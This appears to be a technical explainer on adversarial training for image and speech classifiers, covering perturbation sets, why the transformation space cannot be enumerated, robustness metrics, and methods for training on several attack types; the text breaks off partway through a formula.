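# Choosing Representative Perturbations for Adversarial Training When the Transformation Space Is Too Large to Cover

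## Adversarial training and alterations that leave meaning unchanged

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model robust. The developer alters training inputs to push the current model towards errors, then trains the model on the altered inputs with their original, correct labels. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers but applies equally to speech recognisers.

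A transformation here is an operation that changes an image or sound but not the correct answer. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone tilts or blurs it, and a spoken sentence has the same words in an echoing room. The transformation space contains all such operations, at every strength and in every combination that preserves the meaning for a human. A training run can include only a small fraction of that space, so developers train on a selection and hope that the model will also be robust to the rest.

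### Adversarial examples in images and speech

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong while a person would not. In a famous example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an image-classifying neural network, classified the result as a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the two pictures, which look like the same panda.

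Goodfellow and colleagues made the pattern by computing, for every pixel, which direction, brighter or darker, would raise the network's loss (the number that measures how wrong its output is) and moving the pixel that way. They explained why this works with simple arithmetic. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. Because a photograph has many thousands of pixels, these small changes can add up to a large one even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$.

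Speech recognisers have the same weakness. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. They took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong transcriptions at random for each, and searched for a quiet addition to the sound that would make the network output exactly the chosen phrase. They succeeded every time. On average the addition was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. The result has two limits. The attack needed full access to the network's parameters, and Carlini and Wagner fed the altered files directly to the network, without playing them through a loudspeaker.

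### The min-max objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. They stated it for perturbations added to the input. In a slightly more general notation, which also fits rotations and warps, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

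Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that such pairs come from, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $L$ the loss. $S(x)$ is the perturbation set, also called the threat model, which contains all the altered versions of $x$ that the defender wants the model to withstand. The inner maximum is the loss on the altered version $x'$ where the model does worst, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over the data. The outer minimum means that training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average worst-case loss.

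Neither half has an exact solution for a neural network, so developers alternate approximations. The usual approximation to the inner half is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss when an attacker uses it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the step leaves the perturbation set, the projection $\Pi_{S(x)}$ moves the image back to the nearest point in the set.

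Mądry and colleagues used this attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Many robustness results use CIFAR-10 because its small size lets researchers test methods quickly. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8, in seven steps of size 2. A value of 100 could therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 103. If the gradient points towards a higher value each time, the first two steps give 105 and 107, the third gives 109, and the projection cuts it back to 108. The attack adjusts every other value in the image in the same way at the same time.

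After the seventh step, the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss again, this time with respect to $\theta$, using the altered image and the original label. It then updates the parameters as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies following this gradient when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily anyway. When the same image next comes up, the attack starts over against the updated parameters.

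Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that, at the larger perturbation sizes, networks trained on a one-step attack had no resistance to PGD. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with the seven-step attack, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under a twenty-step version. These figures are old, but people still report accuracy on clean inputs alongside accuracy under attack.

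If the inner maximum is small for an input $x$, no alteration in $S(x)$ can cause a large loss. This guarantee has two limits. First, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, points out that gradient attacks are not guaranteed to find the true worst case, because the loss of a deep network can have more than one local maximum. Second, even with a perfect attack, the guarantee covers only the alterations in $S(x)$.

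### Perturbation sets and the trouble with Lp balls

So what should go into $S(x)$? Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe it informally as the set of examples that count as equivalent to $x$. The common choice is far narrower, an Lp ball:

$$S(x) = \{x + \delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

An $L_p$ ball contains every input within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. L1 adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and L-infinity takes the largest change to any one pixel. The CIFAR-10 attack above used an L-infinity ball of radius 8.

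Lp balls are popular because they are easy to write down and project onto, but they are a poor model of what people see, as a one-pixel shift shows. An image of the digit 1 from MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, can be idealised as a sharp white bar 20 pixels tall on a black background, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Moving the bar one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels along its left edge from white to black and 20 along its right edge from black to white. The L1 distance between the two images is therefore 40, the L2 distance is $\sqrt{40}$, about 6.3, and the L-infinity distance is 1.

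Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained MNIST models on perturbations within balls of radius 10, 2 and 0.3 in those three norms. The shifted bar lies far outside all three balls, though hardly anyone would notice the shift.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about L2 distance. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) plots the L2 and L-infinity distances between an MNIST digit and shifted copies of it. Neither distance stays close to zero for small shifts, as a measure that matched human vision would.

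Enlarging the ball does not help. An L-infinity ball of radius 1 would contain the shifted bar, but also every other possible image. The problem arises well before radius 1. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

A change that is small in Lp distance can also alter what a person sees. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges or corners. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) write that Lp norms do not correlate with human judgement, so they collected human ratings of adversarial images and tested fifteen other image measures as possible replacements.

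Alterations outside the Lp balls, such as fog, warping or recolouring, are called semantic perturbations, and an attacker can search among these too. Xiao and colleagues moved pixels instead of changing their values, and penalised differences in movement between neighbouring pixels so that the picture bent smoothly. On two CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, this warping produced the attacker's chosen wrong label about 99% of the time.

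A perturbation type is a family of alterations of one kind with a strength setting. Small added noise is one type, with $\epsilon$ as its strength, and rotation is another, with a maximum angle. Both have exact formulas, but some types, such as a change of lighting across a real room, do not. For these, Wong and Kolter collect pairs of images before and after the change and train a generator to imitate it. The perturbation set is then everything the generator produces from codes within a fixed distance of zero, so the limit is still a ball, but in the space of codes instead of pixels.

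### Random augmentation compared with adversarial training

Developers used data augmentation long before adversarial attacks became a concern. They apply random rotations, crops or noise to training images to make the data more varied. Adversarial training can use the same alterations, but it searches for the ones that the current model handles worst instead of drawing them at random.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran a clean comparison on MNIST. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on how they drew the noise. With adversarial training it was 17.9%. The weighted sum from earlier explains the gap: random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, so the network seldom meets a hard case. (The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so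 17.9% flatters the method.)

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, made the comparison for rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. They trained the augmented model on one random rotation and shift of each training image. For adversarial training, they drew ten random combinations for each image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. They tested each model with a random alteration and with the worst from a grid of 775 combinations. The results below are for ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs.

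| Training on ImageNet | Unaltered images | Random rotation and shift | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Augmentation helped against random variation but did almost nothing against a searching adversary, who tries or optimises perturbations until the model fails. The gap is not always this wide. On MNIST, augmentation raised accuracy on the grid from 26% to 96%, and worst-of-ten training added less than two points. On CIFAR-10, augmentation raised accuracy from 3% to 59%, and worst-of-ten training raised it further to 69%.

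Engstrom and colleagues also found that gradient attacks, which are very effective inside Lp balls, work badly on rotations. Against the ordinary ImageNet model, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 63%, while trying ten random alterations lowered it to 48%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and position change, and the gradient leads to a nearby one. A developer who adds a perturbation type to the training set therefore has to find an attack that works for that type.

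### Robust, average and union accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. With several attacks there is more than one way to combine the scores. Average accuracy is the mean of the separate robust accuracies. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the list. In symbols, let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets input $i$ right under attack $j$ and 0 otherwise, with $m$ inputs and $n$ attacks:

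$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}, \qquad \text{union} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j} c_{ij}$$

The two can come apart badly, as in this invented case of five inputs and three attacks:

| Input | Noise | Rotation | Recolouring | Right under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | no |
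| 4 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

The average accuracy is 73%, but the union accuracy is 20% because the attacks cause errors on different inputs. An attacker who can choose the attack for each input succeeds on four out of five inputs.

Real models show the same thing. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST model on L-infinity noise alone, then tested it on that noise and on rotations with shifts. Its average accuracy was 45.8%, but its union accuracy was 0.2% because it did well against noise and failed almost completely against rotation. When they tested the same model on L1, L2 and L-infinity noise, its average accuracy was 38.2% and its union accuracy 6.8%. They regard the average as the clearer measure of trade-offs between perturbation types and the union as the natural one for security. Union accuracy is the relevant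 measure for a claim that a model will withstand an adversary who searches for weaknesses.

Union accuracy can be very low. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured it on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, over five attacks: L2 noise, L-infinity noise, warping, recolouring and a distortion based on JPEG compression. A model trained on L-infinity noise scored 0.5%, and one trained on L2 noise scored 12.3%. These scores don't measure robustness to any other attack.

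The min-max objective does not specify $S(x)$, so the developer has to choose it. An Lp ball is convenient but excludes a one-pixel shift, and the full transformation space is too large to cover. Which perturbations should the developer train on, and what would justify believing that a model robust to those is robust to the rest?

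## Why training on every transformation is infeasible

Training on every transformation is infeasible for four reasons: each transformation has too many possible strengths, transformations can be combined, no formula describes the full set, and every altered image takes computing time. The lack of a formula is probably the hardest to overcome, because gradient search can handle some extremely large sets, but only if someone has defined them.

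### Strength settings

Most transformations have one or more numerical parameters. If a developer tries ten levels of each, $d$ parameters give $10^d$ settings. A rotation combined with a shift has three parameters (an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance), so it has 1,000 settings. Barbany Mayor extended this to general affine transformations, which can also slant and stretch the image. These have six parameters, so ten levels of each give a million versions of every training image.

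The number of possible colour changes grows just as fast. In *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2020) recoloured images by replacing each of a pixel's red, green and blue values with a weighted mix of all three plus a constant. This takes twelve numbers, and trying ten values for each gives a trillion combinations. They also divided images into regions and gave each region its own twelve numbers. If every pixel is its own region, recolouring amounts to adding arbitrary noise.

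An elastic warp can move each pixel independently, both horizontally and vertically. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 50,176 pixels and therefore 100,352 warp parameters. If each parameter could take ten values, there would be $10^{100{,}352}$ possible warps. Most of these would scramble the image, but there are still too many smooth, meaningful warps to list.

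Even a grid small enough to search in full may be coarse. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues used five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of 775 settings. On ImageNet they allowed shifts of up to 24 pixels either way, so neighbouring shifts on the grid were 12 pixels apart. Trying every whole-pixel shift with the same angles would take 49 × 49 × 31 = 74,431 settings. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the angles that fool a classifier often lie in separate stretches, with correct answers in between. A model can therefore be right at two neighbouring grid points and wrong between them, unless something limits how fast its loss can change.

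### Combinations

*TestifAI* (2026), which describes a way of testing models on several perturbations at once, argues that real inputs rarely vary in only one way and that nobody can anticipate all the combinations. A street photograph, for example, may be dark, blurred and compressed.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses 21 perturbation types for images, including noise in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms and semantic perturbations such as snow, fog, blur and elastic warping. These types can form 21 × 20 × 19 = 7,980 ordered sequences of three different types. With ten strengths for each type, every sequence has 1,000 settings, so one image would have 7.98 million versions, and a training set of 50,000 images would grow to about 399 billion. This calculation assumes that each type has only one strength parameter, which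 is far too few for a warp.

The order of transformations sometimes matters. Blurring a noisy image smooths the noise away, while adding noise to a blurred image leaves the noise sharp. But Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, found that the order had no significant effect on the strength of their combined attacks. Ignoring order still leaves 1,330 sets of three types and 1.33 million versions of an image, which is too many to train on. Allowing repeats increases the count. Images shared online go through the same operations repeatedly, and *GlobalForge* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated images, imitates this by sampling chains of one to five operations from a pool of seven, with repeats allowed. There are 19,607 such chains, even before counting the different strengths of each operation.

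In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) enumerated a small space of four perturbation types at six levels each, counting "absent" as a level, and ran all $6^4 = 1{,}296$ configurations. Testing their image classifier once on every configuration, with 10,000 test images, took almost 13 million classifications. Using the same six levels for 21 types would give about 22 quadrillion configurations.

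A guided search can look for the configurations with the best trade-off between damage to the model and resemblance to the original input. In tests on images, text and code, the search had to evaluate between 36% and 89% of the space to recover them. That saving is far too small for spaces that are millions of times larger.

Jordan and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a model robust to each transformation separately will be robust to their combinations, so a developer may not be able to leave the combinations out of training. They composed several kinds of small perturbations to approximate what they call the perceptual ball, meaning all the images that look similar to a given one. Each kind had its own limit, and the attack optimised all their parameters together.

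They proved that, for an image with both flat and high-contrast areas, noise and warping together reach images that neither reaches alone. Suppose the attacker may add noise of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and move pixels by up to half a pixel. In a patch of plain sky, neighbouring pixels differ by perhaps 2, so warping hardly changes anything, but noise can change a pixel by 8. At the edge of a roof, neighbouring pixels may differ by 100, so moving them half a pixel can change a value by 50, far more than the noise limit allows. An image that contains both changes therefore requires both noise and warping.

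The extra images also allow stronger attacks. Jordan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on combined noise and warping, then attacked it with different limits on the noise and the warping. The last column gives LPIPS multiplied by 1,000. LPIPS is a perceptual distance computed with a neural network, and lower values mean a less noticeable change.

| Noise limit | Warp limit (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS distance |
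|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 |

Adding a warp of less than half a pixel to the noise attack lowered accuracy from 36.1% to 22.8% and made the result look slightly closer to the original. With both limits at their highest, accuracy fell below 10%, even though the network had trained on this combination. A network trained on noise alone did worse, at 5.4%. These figures come from one small network in 2019, and the evidence on visibility comes from automatic measures rather than human raters, but they are enough to show that combinations are not redundant.

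### A set without a formula

Enumerating a set requires a rule for deciding what belongs to it. For an Lp ball, that rule is a one-line calculation. A transformation belongs to the transformation space if a person would still give the transformed input the same label, and the only sure way to check this is to ask people.

Laidlaw and colleagues wrote down what a formula would look like for a narrower set, the alterations that people cannot notice:

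$$d^*(x, x') \le \epsilon^*$$

Here $d^*$ is how different the two images appear to a person, and $\epsilon^*$ is the threshold at which a person notices the difference, which may vary from image to image. The set resembles an Lp ball, but nobody can compute $d^*$. Laidlaw and colleagues call the set "intractable to compute without a human in the loop" and use LPIPS in place of $d^*$. The full transformation space is larger, since it also includes obvious changes, such as thick fog around a dog that is still clearly recognizable.

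There is also a more formal argument that no one should expect an exact formula. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image $x$, any image $x_1$ with the same label is closer than any image $x_2$ with a different one:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2)$$

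If a developer had such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to build a perfect classifier. The classifier would give each new image the label of its nearest example, which alignment guarantees is correct. Constructing the distance is therefore at least as hard as solving the original classification task. This argument applies only to a distance that is right about every image, and one that is right about most images may still be useful.

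Writing down the wrong formula can also cause errors. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST model that was proven to keep its answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered images within that limit so that people read a different digit. The model agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images made automatically and on 12% of those made by hand. It erred by keeping its original answer, as proved, even though the digit people saw had changed.

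Even for rotation, which has an exact formula, the set of acceptable versions of an image can't be specified exactly, because a photograph in the dataset may already be tilted. If the camera was 25 degrees off level, rotating the image another 30 degrees in the same direction tilts it by 55 degrees, while rotating it 30 degrees the other way leaves it only 5 degrees off. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, point out that nobody knows where a given image lies in the range of acceptable versions. They instead search a fixed range around each image, which can include versions outside the acceptable set.

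Brightness also has no single numerical limit that suits every image. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, note that brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark photograph but hides them in a bright one. They replaced the raw settings with a measure of visual change from 0 to 1 and used experiments with people to find how much change human vision tolerates. For artificial frost, the limit for recognising cars was 0.84.

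Those experiments took about 2,000 participants for eight transformations and a single task. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) used 7,718 participants for 14 transformations. At 250 participants per transformation, the lower of the two rates, testing the 7,980 ordered sequences of three would take nearly two million participants. The results would apply only to the task those participants performed.

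### Computing cost

Even if the developer replaces the full space with a list of attacks, training on every listed attack at every step multiplies the computation by the length of the list, as Wang and colleagues note, and each attack already takes a lot of computation because it contains its own search. With the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used, one image needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the parameter update, while ordinary training needs one in total. Twenty-one such attacks would need 168 gradient computations per image. The 7,980 sequences would need 63,840, even with only one short search per sequence instead of a trial of all 1,000 of its settings.

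Some searches require more computation. When Chen and colleagues required each altered image to stay above a threshold of structural similarity (SSIM), every step of the attack needed a second loop to bring the image back above the threshold. If that loop takes $m$ rounds and the attack takes $n$ steps, the computation grows with $m \times n$ instead of $n$.

Grid search needs no gradients, but it has to run the model at every grid point. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that using it in training would multiply training time by roughly the number of grid points, which could easily be 100 or 1,000. They therefore used grid search only for testing, as did Barbany Mayor. At ten levels per parameter, even a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would make room for only three more parameters on the same budget.

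### Gradient search as an alternative to enumeration

One could object that the size of the set shouldn't matter, because nobody enumerates an Lp ball either. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can change by at most 8, it can take 17 values. That makes roughly $10^{3{,}780}$ altered images, yet seven gradient steps usually find one that is bad enough to be worth training on. If the model withstands the worst case, it withstands all the others.

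Luo, Mobahi and Bengio (2020) argue in *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* that random sampling becomes infeasible when a transformation has many parameters, because the number of samples needed to cover the range grows exponentially. They replace the samples with a single perturbation, computed from the gradient and then restricted to a smooth warp or a natural-looking recolouring. In one example, the model correctly labelled a picture a garbage truck with 61% confidence, but labelled it a minibus after a warp.

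The objection is correct that an exponential number of settings is not in itself a barrier when a perturbation type has a formula and its loss behaves well. But Luo and colleagues had to specify that structure by hand. Their warp assumes that a small patch keeps its brightness as it moves, and it penalises large or uneven movement. Recolouring needed a separate rule that preserves edges. The gradient then leads to a damaging member of the family, but it doesn't show which other families belong in the perturbation set, so the set is still undefined.

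Following a gradient also requires the output to vary smoothly with the transformation's strength, which many transformations don't allow. Hu and colleagues found 45 transformations in two software collections that could plausibly cause a hazard, and 14 of them had no continuous range of strengths. The system under test can also respond discontinuously. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) studied a system that estimates an aircraft's position from an image of the runway. They left out shifts because a small one can make the detector switch from one candidate runway to another, which makes the estimated position jump.

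Rotations and shifts of ordinary photographs have gradients, but gradient attacks work badly on them, as Engstrom and colleagues found on all three of their datasets. The figures show the accuracy that remained after an attack, so a lower number means a better search.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, trained with random augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% | 66.0% |
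| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 66.1% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% | 32.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack reduced accuracy only to 62.7%, while the grid reduced it to 2.8%. In the last column, the gradient attack did not reduce accuracy at all, while the grid cut it in half. A developer who relied on the gradient attack would have wrongly concluded that this model was fully robust to rotations and shifts.

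Gradient search succeeds with the 3,072 parameters of an Lp perturbation but, surprisingly, fails with the three parameters of a rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the heights of the peaks in the loss. Inside an Lp ball the peaks tend to be about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches, but for rotations and shifts many are low. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search little guidance. They suggest that having so few parameters also makes the search harder, presumably because a search stuck on a low peak has few directions in which to leave it.

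The failure also occurs beyond older image classifiers. Theau and Ducoffe tested a recent gradient attack on their landing system with 100 runway images. The attack did no better than random search when it could change only the camera's roll angle, and worse when it could also change contrast. With roll limited to 10 degrees and moderate changes in contrast, the median position error the attack found levelled off at around 500 metres. A global search, which assumes a limit on how fast the error can change, passed 1,000 metres within two seconds.

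Gradient-free searches exist for somewhat larger problems. Barbany Mayor used evolution strategies, which store the worst transformation found so far for each image and sample near it the next time that image comes up. This still required hand-chosen limits, such as 30 degrees of rotation and scaling between 0.6 and 1.4. A developer replacing enumeration with search therefore has to define each perturbation type, choose its limits, and check the search against a stronger one. For a type with many parameters and an uneven loss, there may be no stronger search that is practical to run.

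## The case for training on a sampled list of perturbation types

A developer who can't define the whole transformation space can still write a list. It might contain noise in several norms, blur, fog, warping and recolouring, each with an attack that searches for damaging settings. Training then spreads its effort over the list, and the perturbation set becomes the union of the entries:

$$S(x) = S_1(x) \cup S_2(x) \cup \dots \cup S_n(x)$$

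The argument for a diverse list is that a model trained on one perturbation type tends to overfit to it, and that developers can add the types they find missing. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 model on L1, L2 and L-infinity noise, and it scored 52.4% on a spatial attack not used in training. Adding a spatial attack to the list raised the score to 68.9% and left robustness to noise about the same. Wang and colleagues started with a list of three noise attacks and added semantic perturbation types three at a time. Average robust accuracy rose steadily, though robustness to noise fell slightly.

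Training a separate model for each perturbation type does not reliably solve the problem. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two models, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither. A single model therefore has to learn to resist every type on the list, and the main design question is how to divide its training among them.

### Running every attack on every image

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies, which both begin by running all $n$ attacks on each training image. This produces $n$ altered versions, $x'_1$ to $x'_n$. The "max" strategy trains only on the version with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them:

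$$L_{\max} = \max_{k} L(\theta, x'_k, y), \qquad L_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(\theta, x'_k, y)$$

Suppose an image has a loss of 0.4 under noise, 2.1 under rotation and 0.8 under recolouring. Max updates the model on the rotated image alone, while Avg updates it on all three using their mean loss of 1.1.

Max is designed for union accuracy, because it approximates the worst case over the whole list, and avg is designed for average accuracy. But Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, describe a practical argument for avg: max discards attacks that the developer has already computed, and its choice between two attacks with nearly equal losses is almost arbitrary.

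Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected to both strategies because each attack searches alone, as if the other kinds of noise did not exist. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), merges the attacks into one search. At every step it proposes one move per norm, projects each result onto that norm's own ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss:

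$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{p}\left(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\right), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L(\theta, x + \delta_p^{(t+1)}, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise, $v_p$ is the move that raises the loss fastest for a given step size in norm $p$, and $\Pi_p$ is the projection. The L-infinity move changes every pixel by the same amount. The L2 move changes pixels in proportion to their gradients, and the L1 move concentrates the change in the few pixels with the largest gradients. The search can switch moves at each step. All three moves use the same gradient, so MSD takes about twice as much computation as training on one norm, while max and avg take about three times as much.

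Maini and colleagues reported that MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for the simpler strategies. Later tests found a smaller advantage over max, with a gain of three points in Madaan and colleagues' experiments and none in Croce and Hein's. MSD also requires the perturbations to share one search space. Noise in three norms meets this requirement because each kind is added to the pixels, but a step in noise can't continue a search over rotation angles. A developer whose list mixes noise with fog and rotation therefore has to use separate attacks.

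### Drawing one attack per batch

Madaan and colleagues conjectured that training needs to cover the whole list of attacks over time, but not all at once. Their stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one attack at random, with equal probability, for each batch (the group of images that share one parameter update). The amount of computation therefore doesn't depend on the length of the list. With 21 seven-step attacks, SAT needs eight gradient computations per image, compared with 168 for using every attack.

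The method works as a cheap version of avg. If $k$ is the attack drawn, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_k\left[\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x'_k, y)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x'_k, y)$$

which is exactly the avg gradient. Individual updates are noisier, but they point in the same direction on average. One would therefore expect SAT to match avg and to inherit its weakness, which is that it does not specifically aim at the worst attack.

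Madaan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit that expectation. SAT reached a union accuracy of 35.0% after 5.5 hours of training, avg reached 34.1% after 16.9 hours, and max reached 39.7% after 16.3 hours. They concluded that sampling saves time without improving robustness. To improve robustness, they added a penalty for inconsistent predictions on different versions of an image and a network that learns what noise to add. With both additions, union accuracy reached 41.4% after 8.4 hours.

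Croce and Hein changed the sampling probabilities instead. Their extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) uses only L1 and L-infinity attacks, because for a linear classifier resisting those two also gives resistance to the norms in between. It chooses norm $p$ with probability

$$\frac{\mathrm{rerr}_p}{\mathrm{rerr}_1 + \mathrm{rerr}_\infty}$$

where $\mathrm{rerr}_p$ is the model's recent error rate under that attack. If the model gets 80% of images wrong under L1 noise and 50% wrong under L-infinity noise, L1 gets 62% of the batches. The error rates come from batches that the method has attacked anyway, so they cost nothing extra. Croce and Hein found that equal probabilities already work well when training from scratch. The rule is meant for fine-tuning (a short further round of training on an existing model), where the model may start out strong against one norm and helpless against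 the other.

They compared all five methods on CIFAR-10 with noise in the three norms, using a small network. The fine-tuned models started from a model trained on L-infinity noise, which had a union accuracy of 7.7%, and were then trained for three epochs (passes through the data).

| Method | Union, fine-tuned | Time per epoch | Union, from scratch | Average, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
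| SAT | 41.0% | 161 s | 40.4% | 54.2% |
| Avg | 40.6% | 479 s | 40.1% | 53.8% |
| Max | 42.2% | 466 s | 44.0% | 53.4% |
| MSD | 42.6% | 306 s | 43.9% | 53.4% |
| E-AT | 42.2% | 160 s | 42.4% | 54.2% |

In fine-tuning, E-AT matched max with a third of the compute. SAT again matched avg and came within about a point of max. In training from scratch, however, max beat SAT by 3.6 points in union accuracy. This gap doesn't appear in the last column, which reports the average, where SAT was slightly ahead of max.

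On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised a model's union accuracy from 0.0% to 21.7%, while SAT raised it to 19.4%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling rule, because E-AT also drops the L2 attack.

Small differences like these deserve caution, because the same method can give quite different results when different groups run it. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, also trained a small network from scratch with E-AT on CIFAR-10. Their network scored 35.0% under L-infinity noise and 55.7% under L2 noise, while Croce and Hein's scored 43.0% and 66.4% at practically the same limits. The two groups used slightly different networks, training settings and test attacks, and those differences evidently affected the scores more than the choice among the five methods in the table.

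### How Calibrated Adversarial Sampling chooses an attack

SAT does not take training progress into account, and E-AT uses only which attack currently causes the most errors. Neither measures whether another batch of a given attack would help. An attack with a high error rate may be hard to learn, or training on it may reduce robustness to other attacks, as Wang and colleagues found for many pairs in their list of 21.

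Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), which appeared at ACM Multimedia in November 2026, treats the choice of which attack to train on as a multi-armed bandit problem. In such a problem, a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts must balance playing the machines that have paid well against trying those that might pay better. In CAS, each attack is a machine, and the payout is an estimate of how much training on that attack improves robustness across the list.

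The reward for attack $v$ has two parts, $R_v = R_v^{\mathrm{self}} + R_v^{\mathrm{tradeoff}}$. The first measures how fast the loss under $v$ itself is falling:

$$R_v^{\mathrm{self}} = -\,w_v\,\frac{\sum_j (s_j - \bar s)(\ell_j - \bar\ell)}{\sum_j (s_j - \bar s)^2}$$

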